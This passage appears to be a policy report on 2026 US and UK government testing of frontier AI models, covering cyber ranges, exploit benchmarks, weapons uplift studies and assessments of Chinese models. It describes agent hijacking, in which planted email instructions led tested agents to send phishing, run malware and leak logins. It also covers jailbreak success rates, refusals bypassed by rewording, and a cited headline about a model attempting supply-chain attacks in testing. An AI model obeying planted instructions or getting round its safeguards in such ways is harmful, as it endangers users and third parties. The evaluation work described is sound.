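The clause against licensing limits only what section 3 authorises, not the government's other powers, and the administration used some of those within weeks. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the resulting ban on foreigners using it "chaotic". Later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted, before releasing them to the public in July. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

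Critics on the right and left concluded that the scheme was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left, both described it as de facto licensing. They are right that developers are under pressure to comply, but the scheme lacks some features of a licence. A developer that gives in to an informal request has much less to challenge than one refused a licence, which would normally receive a decision with reasons and could challenge it.

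A developer pressured into giving access can hand over a model but leave the tester to work out the best tools and prompts for it. The test may then underestimate the model's capabilities.

### How models reach the testers

CAISI and its predecessor got access to models through agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these on 29 August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project, an online reference site. They gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not cover every leading company or provide for public reporting.

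In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed too, and CAISI renegotiated the earlier agreements to match its new instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement became part of the dispute over who should lead, and Lawfare reported that CAISI took the page down that month.

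Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. If a model refuses to plan a break-in, testers learn about the refusal but not how well the model could plan one. An adversary who stole the model or tricked it into complying could use that skill, so a national security tester needs to measure it. A public safety tester needs the same measurement, but must also test the public version, because its safeguards determine what help an ordinary criminal can get. An agreement that provides only one version is therefore not enough for public safety testing.

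The arrangement creates a security risk because an unprotected copy of a dangerous model is worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service also warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The secure storage and access logs reported in the August framework are therefore sensible precautions.

The centre relies on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce for the secret knowledge it lacks. The US AI Safety Institute set up the taskforce in November 2024 and chaired it. Members share experts and equipment, develop tests together and run joint exercises in which specialists attack or misuse a model to find its weaknesses. The subjects range from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. Ten national laboratories were among the first participants, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute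 Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and by May 2026 the taskforce drew on more than ten agencies. The May agreements allow tests in classified environments and let evaluators from across government take part.

TRAINS weakens the argument that only an intelligence agency can do this work. A civilian centre can bring in an NSA specialist to write a cyber test and a weapons laboratory to mark answers about nuclear materials, while remaining the developers' point of contact. This arrangement depends on other agencies continuing to lend people, which they have less reason to do if the president has put one of them in charge of a rival process.

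The NSA also wants models for its own use. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

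In a separate directive signed on 5 June, Trump told the security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. The NSA therefore deals with the same companies as both an evaluator and a customer. Those roles can conflict even if everyone behaves well, because a customer wants the model soon and with few restrictions, while an evaluator may have to recommend a delay or more restrictions.

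### The British arrangement

Britain has kept a civilian body, UK AISI, in charge of leading government AI testing and connected it to defence, policing and the security services. One of its partners, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The institute can therefore draw on an intelligence agency's knowledge without letting that agency make the decision.

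CAISI was in a similar position before June 2026, with TRAINS supporting it. The main difference is that no British order has given GCHQ's director the power to decide which models count as dangerous. The British institute also has about eight times the American centre's budget, so it can hire more of its own specialists and rely less on borrowed ones.

The institute still has no power to compel a test. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle said he would put the voluntary testing agreements into law and make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Neither change has happened, and the institute's move to the Cabinet Office has brought it closer to the prime minister.

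Legal powers would matter most when a developer refused access or demanded the removal of an awkward finding. They could also make ordinary cooperation slower and more formal. The British institute has avoided that so far, but if a developer refuses access, it can respond only with publicity and political pressure.

### One agency sets and applies the standard

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, objects to the NSA's director both setting the test standard and deciding which models meet it. Its proposal, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch errors. If the benchmark contained too many tasks that one company's models happen to do well, the director could designate that company's model and miss a more dangerous competitor. An outside assessor might spot the flaw by running other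 tests, whereas the designers are likely to repeat their own assumptions.

The objection is slightly overstated, because the order requires the director to consult other officials, including the head of CISA. But CISA also helps build the benchmark, and all of these officials work for the same president and have no duty to publish a disagreement.

The federation proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess the evaluation standards, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. These centres are organisations outside the civil service that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Several already have staff with security clearances, secure buildings and experience with the agencies concerned. The federation accepts that involving them would add time and expense.

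The federation favours these centres because they don't depend on money from AI developers. That removes one conflict of interest, but the centres would still have another, because the federation wants the Department of War, which includes the NSA, to choose the assessors. A centre that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its benchmark is poor. The proposal would be stronger if a civilian body such as NIST chose the assessors, or if Congress received their reports directly.

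The White House has also turned to private auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors would be independent of the NSA, but the companies they check would choose and pay them. They could usefully examine a company's internal controls, though they would struggle to check a classified government benchmark unless officials showed it to them.

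### When the tester also attacks

The best reason to let the NSA measure attack capability is that it breaks into foreign networks, so it knows what a useful attack looks like. It also defends classified and military networks, which gives it an interest in finding weaknesses early. But its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks. They said it was also assessing how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, Defense One reported.

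If a test reveals a flaw in common software, the agency could keep it secret to use against an adversary. The agency might also want to keep a model from the public for longer to preserve an advantage. No public evidence shows that either has happened under the 2026 order, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing with a classified benchmark.

One precedent involves the same two agencies. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The NSA had promoted the method. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes at each step. Each step outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of the point *sQ* and takes the *x*-coordinate of *sP* as the next secret number.

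In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed how this could hide a back door. Whoever chose the points might know a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. They could reconstruct *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, then multiply it by *e* to get *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and all the later output. They could then read messages that the method was supposed to protect. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of having kept *e*.

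In September 2013 The New York Times reported that internal NSA memos, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later removed it from the standard. Outside experts who reviewed the affair for NIST in 2014 said that NIST could take the NSA's advice but needed enough cryptographers of its own to assess it and reject it when warranted.

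The episode supports the worry about an agency with two missions, but it also suggests that putting the work in a civilian agency is not sufficient protection. NIST, a civilian agency, had relied on a more expert partner whose interests differed from the public's, as CAISI might rely on the NSA through TRAINS. Publication helped because Shumow and Ferguson could examine the method and find the problem. Nobody outside government can examine the 2026 benchmark in that way. A bad threshold would probably do less damage than a weakness built into encryption, since it would misjudge a few models rather than expose everyone's messages, but it could go unnoticed for longer.

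Encryption became part of the dispute again in December 2026, when the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause research into breaking the encryption that protects online banking and private messages. VandeHei (2026) likened the situation to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

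If the agency did make such a request, public safety could justify it, because a published method of breaking encryption would expose nearly everyone before banks and phone makers could replace the encryption. The request would also suit an agency that reads foreign communications and wants to keep a new way of reading them secret. Both aims are reasons for the same pause at first. Once a method existed, however, public safety would require warning the people who rely on the broken encryption, while an agency that wanted to use the method would have a reason not to warn them.

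### CAISSI's money, leaders and independence

CAISSI is the obvious civilian counterweight to the NSA, but it has only $10 million a year to pay for staff, computing and tests across several fields. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for the spy agencies, which is 900 times CAISSI's annual budget. The comparison is rough, because the agencies will use the chips for much more than testing, but it gives an idea of which agencies could run large tests on their own computers.

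The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its choice, a former Anthropic researcher named Burns, within days of hiring him. Anthropic was then at odds with the administration over military use of its models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took the job and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said his appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). It had not named one by early November.

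By then the centre's staff had two more managers, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited in about April to help run the centre. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and work under the two men. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November cited two former government officials who said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

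Supporters of the arrangement say it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official also blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. This argument has some merit, because the June order had left NIST with only a consulting role, and good test results are of little use if the people making decisions never see them.

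Critics fear that White House staff could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. The Associated Press reported no case of anyone changing a result. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews. His office had also proposed putting a large evaluation centre under the intelligence director. Closer contact with him may bring the centre influence, but it also gives him more control over its work.

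UK AISI kept publishing after Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, so being close to the head of government need not stop a testing body from reporting. Its freedom to report may depend less on its place in government than on whether it has a settled budget, a permanent leader and a recognised right to publish what it finds. CAISI has none of these, though Congress could provide some of them by law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has planned a bill to give CAISI a formal legal basis, according to the American Institute of Physics.

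## Measuring cyber and weapons capability for both aims

The national security and public safety aims overlap most in tests of hacking and weapons skills, because criminals and hostile states can use the same attack, as in the hospital case. In its forecast of the cyber threat to 2027, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI tools to enable more state and non-state groups to break into systems, and poor security to help both state-linked attackers and criminals.

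The mix of attackers varies with the target. The NCSC's chief executive blamed hostile states for three-quarters of cyberattacks on British infrastructure, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a notice from the defence think tank RUSI. A small firm or a clinic probably has more to fear from criminals. National security testers should therefore mostly simulate well-defended networks, like those of a ministry or an arms company. Public safety testers should also simulate simple, badly defended ones, because many people depend on them.

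### How a cyber range and an exploit benchmark work

Testers often start with short tasks that each need one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. UK AISI has used 70 such tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to someone with a technical job but little security experience to those suited to specialists with more than ten years' experience. The results don't show whether a model can combine these skills into an attack.

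A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack. Specialists put weaknesses in the network and arrange them into a sequence of steps. Testers give the model initial access, a goal, and a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They then record the last step it reaches without help. "The Last Ones", a UK AISI range, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

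An exploit benchmark covers one part of an attack in more depth. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks, each built on a real flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model gets the flaw and has to develop the exploit. Its score depends on how far it gets, from crashing the software to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Since the model starts with a known flaw, the benchmark doesn't measure how well it finds new ones.

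### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
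| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |
| Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the previous month's strongest open-weight model, which reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's ten runs varied widely. One reached step 32, so given the model's overall average, the other nine must have averaged about step 15.

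Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for 1 success in 10 is 0.25% to 44.5%. This range matters for estimating the danger because an attacker can try again. A 90% chance of at least one success would take four attempts at the top of the range and about 900 at the bottom. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American model is less doubtful. If the two were equally good, a difference as large as 1 success against 7 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, and one as large as 1 against 6 about 6% of the time.

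For 0 successes in 41, the same method gives an interval from 0 to 8.6%. A model with a 7% chance on every task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty, so Kimi K3 may still be able to write such an exploit. But even the top of the interval is far below the American average of 49%. The calculation treats the 41 tasks as a random sample of similar problems, but they all come from one piece of software, so we can't infer how Kimi K3 would do against a different kind of program.

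The assessment also places models on a single scale of cyber ability, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

new odds = old odds × 10^(extra points ÷ 400)

A model with a 20% chance of solving a task has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. An extra 400 points multiplies those odds by 10, to 2.5, which raises the chance of success to 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 71%. The same 400 points would raise a 1% chance to only 9%, and a 90% chance to 99%. How much a gap in points changes the chance of success therefore depends on how hard the task is for the weaker model.

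The scale borrows from item response theory, a method examiners use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. It lets testers compare models that took different tests. But the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and the model's place on the scale is based on ExploitBench alone, while other models were placed using several kinds of task. The institutes therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. Even that margin could be too narrow if the model is unusually good or bad at exploits compared with other hacking skills.

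### A lead or a warning

Many readers took the assessment as a measure of America's lead. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The gap interests officials who judge security by how their country compares with its rivals. The institutes encouraged this reading by opening their summary with the gap and mentioning the one completed attack only in the details.

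The measured lead was soon out of date. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The benchmark can't measure progress beyond a perfect score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian website, reported that the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in training. Either way, the old version is now a poor guide to how far ahead American models are.

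The other reading concerns a model that anyone could soon download. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if given initial access and told to. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The superiority of American models such as GPT-6 Astra does not protect a clinic with a network like that, because an attacker only has to get past the clinic's defences. For public safety, the single completed run is the most important result in the assessment.

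The result also comes from an easy setting. The Last Ones was built with a route through it, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. Even so, evidence from actual attacks suggests that the danger is real. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen this rise since September. The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. But it said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack. On this evidence, AI has made ordinary attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so basic defences are still worth having.

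### How far open-weight models lag

How soon a dangerous skill becomes freely available depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated the lag by matching open-weight models to earlier closed models with similar scores and comparing release dates. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on cyber ranges. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

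The institute was less confident in the comparison on ranges because it had fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model that its developer can't monitor or withdraw. The lag also makes tests of closed models useful as forecasts, since whatever a model can do with its safeguards off may be available to everyone about half a year later. The same capability may also be cheaper by then. A full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as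 far.

The lag was about the same at the end of the year. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newer model with one Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, a lag of four or five months. The two models did about equally well on three new ranges with better defences than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reported that one of those ranges has antivirus software on every machine and that each successful run cost about $42. Neither model finished the institute's hardest range.

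A constant lag is therefore only partly reassuring. An official tracking the contest with China would see little change between July and December. But by December, freely available models could break into networks that follow basic security advice, whereas in July they could break into only weakly defended ones.

### The December 2026 result on the hardest range

On 1 December, UK AISI published its first results from that hardest range, called Zero Energy. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route, so the models have to find one that its builders did not intend. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that the institute worked on the range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps,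 and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. The exact confidence interval for its success rate is 74% to 100%, so even at the low end it would solve the range most of the time. The models also formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones only in April.

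The result is weaker evidence about a well-guarded company because Zero Energy had no active defenders and a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than the testers had planned. An earlier test by Irregular, a private evaluator, suggests that the missing defenders matter. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% for simulated network attacks but 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. If attackers' AI has improved much more at breaking in than at avoiding detection, a range with people or software watching for intruders would now be more informative than a larger range without them.

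Officials concerned with either aim could use the finding. UK AISI said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the company's highest level for cyber capability. Although the NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency, its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns "all organisations" that progress in frontier models changes the risks they face.

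Testers should keep the older ranges even though the best models now beat them. The Last Ones no longer separates the leading American models very well, but testers can still use it to detect when a cheap or downloadable model becomes good enough to threaten a small firm. If they only built harder tests, they would learn less and less about the models that ordinary criminals use.

### Uplift studies for weapons

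Testers can measure cyber capability by letting a model attack a simulated network. Because they can't let a model help someone make a real weapon, they test weapons capability with written questions, harmless laboratory work, and uplift studies.

An uplift study is usually a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group with a model or a group with only the internet, give both groups the same task, and compare how many people succeed. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group does better just because its members are more able.

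In UK AISI's study of written laboratory instructions for viruses, the odds of success were 4.7 times as high with a model as in the internet group. That ratio is hard to interpret without the internet group's success rate. If 20% of that group had succeeded, the ratio would imply a 54% success rate with a model, or between 41% and 66% across the study's confidence interval. If only 1% had succeeded, it would imply about 4.5%. Officials estimating how many people could do something dangerous need both success rates as well as the ratio.

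Evaluators also need to know how useful a written plan would be in practice. The UK AI Security Institute had AI-written instructions scored on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing, and tested a selection of them in a laboratory. The tests make the scores more credible, but they don't establish whether a novice could carry out the instructions, since laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice.

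The choice of volunteers for a study depends on the aim. A hostile government already employs trained chemists and biologists, so researchers would have to recruit skilled people to measure what a model would add to that government's weapons programme. A study of novices is more relevant to terrorists and lone criminals, who concern both national security and public safety officials.

Specialists disagree more about how to run these trials than about their value. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* draws on interviews with 16 people experienced in the method, in fields from biosecurity to education. They described a tension between the usual assumptions of a randomised trial and the rapid evolution of AI systems. For example, a study can take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends. People in the comparison group, who are restricted to "the internet", may also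 now get AI-written answers from a search engine, which would reduce the measured uplift without making the model less dangerous.

On 24 November, CAISSI released the first public draft of common guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026, SP 2400-801), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". Shared methods would serve both aims, because a difference between two studies may now come from the volunteers, the task or the comparison group rather than the models. The guidance would be most useful if it led researchers to report each group's success rate and whether the model's safeguards were on.

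### DualChem

CAISSI's other recent work on weapons is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark. It was developed with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, under an agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

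DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The questions are ambiguous because either a chemist with a legitimate purpose or a poisoner could ask them, whereas most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered around half of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

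The models' willingness to answer is more worrying than their accuracy. Scale expected them to refuse more often when a question was high-risk and offered little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Their judgements of how serious a question was also differed significantly from the experts'.

This benchmark combines a capability test with a safeguard test, which is useful for both aims as long as readers keep the two results apart. A model could improve its safeguard result by refusing every ambiguous question, but it would then be useless to honest chemists and might not make the public any safer. Scale's researcher also described the benchmark as a way to study how much a novice gains from a model. It can do so only indirectly, because it scores whether answers are correct, and an uplift study would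 still have to test whether a novice could understand and use them.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. Scale also has a commercial interest in the result, since it hopes to build similar benchmarks for the government in other fields. Independent reviewers with access to the questions could address both concerns.

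### Testing with safeguards off or on

For any of these tests, someone has to decide whether the model keeps its refusals and filters. The two conditions answer different questions.

| Condition | What testers learn | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | The most the model can do | Officials planning for theft of the model or its use by a hostile state; anyone forecasting what open-weight models will soon do |
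| Safeguards on | How much help an ordinary user can get | Police, regulators and developers trying to prevent crime |
| Open-weight model as released | The least help that users can expect, since they can remove the safeguards later | Both groups |

OpenAI's models show how much it can matter whether a model is tested with safeguards on or off. With safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra is clearly more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. With safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer attempts succeed against the newer model, but each success may give the attacker a far more capable assistant, so neither test alone is enough to judge whether the public is safer.

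Comparisons can mislead when models are tested under different conditions. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards but left Kimi K3's in place. This was a reasonably fair comparison of ability, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but it is misleading about what criminals can use. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, and the assessment doesn't report how well those versions would do. Some of them might give an ordinary criminal less help than Kimi K3 does, even though they are much better at hacking. The assessment discloses the difference in safeguards, but a headline about Kimi K3 being "well behind" leaves it out.

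UK AISI's December comparison had the same mismatch. Faisal noted that Claude Mythos 5 ran without safeguards, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot had released it. Their similar scores mean that anyone can now download a model with about as much hacking ability as Anthropic's had in June with its protections removed. To say which model currently helps criminals more, the institute would also have to run Mythos 5 with its safeguards on and publish both scores.

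## Tests that serve mainly one aim

Some government tests are much more useful for one aim than for the other, unlike tests of a model's hacking ability, which hospitals and defence ministries can both use. The clearest examples for national security are the American assessments of Chinese models, which measure a rival's progress as well as the flaws in its products. For public safety, the clearest examples are British studies of how chatbots affect their users.

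### The American assessments of Chinese models

The series began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model became popular worldwide in early 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and the centre published its results that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

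CAISI (2026) later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, mainly against GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June and compares it with American models, mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Measure | DeepSeek (September 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | About 8 months behind the US frontier | Similar to GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier |
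| Cost | A comparable US model cost 35% less | From 53% cheaper to 41% dearer than GPT-5.4 mini | Not measured |
| Hijacking of agents | 12 times as likely as US frontier models to obey an attacker | Not measured | Resisted every public attack tried |
| Jailbreaks | Answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models | Not measured | Refused most malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak |
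| Chinese government claims | Repeated four times as many false or misleading ones as US models | Not measured | Not measured |
| Adoption | Downloads up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | Not measured | Not measured |

Agents, the AI systems that use tools on someone's behalf, can be hijacked. An agent reading its user's email may find an attacker's instructions in a message and follow them as if they came from the user. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details. The summary's "12 times" is hard to use without the underlying rates, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. A firm would need those rates to decide whether to let an agent read its email.

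CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2. The centre then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Buyers should therefore not assume that DeepSeek's poor result holds for Chinese models in general.

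GLM-5.2's safeguards had a different weakness. The model refused most of a set of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no such purpose, it never refused. Its refusals seem to depend on how a request is worded, so they would do little against a criminal who described the work as routine testing. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI treats all these figures as a lower bound on misuse because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model.

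### How far behind, and by whose tests

The measured gap between DeepSeek's V4 Pro and American models depends heavily on the choice of capability tests. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

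Developers can train for public tests, on purpose or by accident, so the private ones probably better indicate how models will do on new tasks. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, which guards well against choosing tests that favor American models. This still leaves open which skills should count. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and a different weighting would give a different lag.

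On CAISI's overall scale, V4 Pro scores 800 points and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. That is a large difference for a company choosing a model for difficult work, but a criminal using a model for an easier task might not notice it.

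### What CAISI kept and dropped

The assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 measure only capability. The count of Chinese government claims was still in use in a later CAISI report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which gave models a "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment score". The reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 omit it, even though CAISI's mandate still includes malign foreign influence. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 covered only cyber capability.

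CAISI stopped comparing costs after the result had turned in China's favour. In 2025, GPT-5 mini was cheaper than DeepSeek's model, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them. CAISI sensibly measured the full cost of solving a task, because list prices can mislead. GPT-5.4 mini's list price for uncached input was less than half of V4 Pro's, yet it cost more to use on most of the benchmarks.

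The timing is weak evidence that CAISI hid bad news, though it does look awkward. CAISI published the unfavourable result prominently, and in its GLM-5.2 assessment it restored the hijacking and jailbreak tests it had left out of the V4 Pro one. Overall, its reports have become narrower and cover market position less.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NIST lists an American assessment of the model. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested it and reported on 30 October that its ability to write exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A comparison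 with the previous version is useful to defenders because it shows how fast a freely available tool is improving, regardless of who is ahead.

### Safety findings and trade competition

The DeepSeek report can be criticized for mixing safety with trade. It covers prices and market share alongside malware and stolen passwords, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Because his department promotes American exports, readers in other countries have reason to wonder whether it would publish an equally harsh report on an American model.

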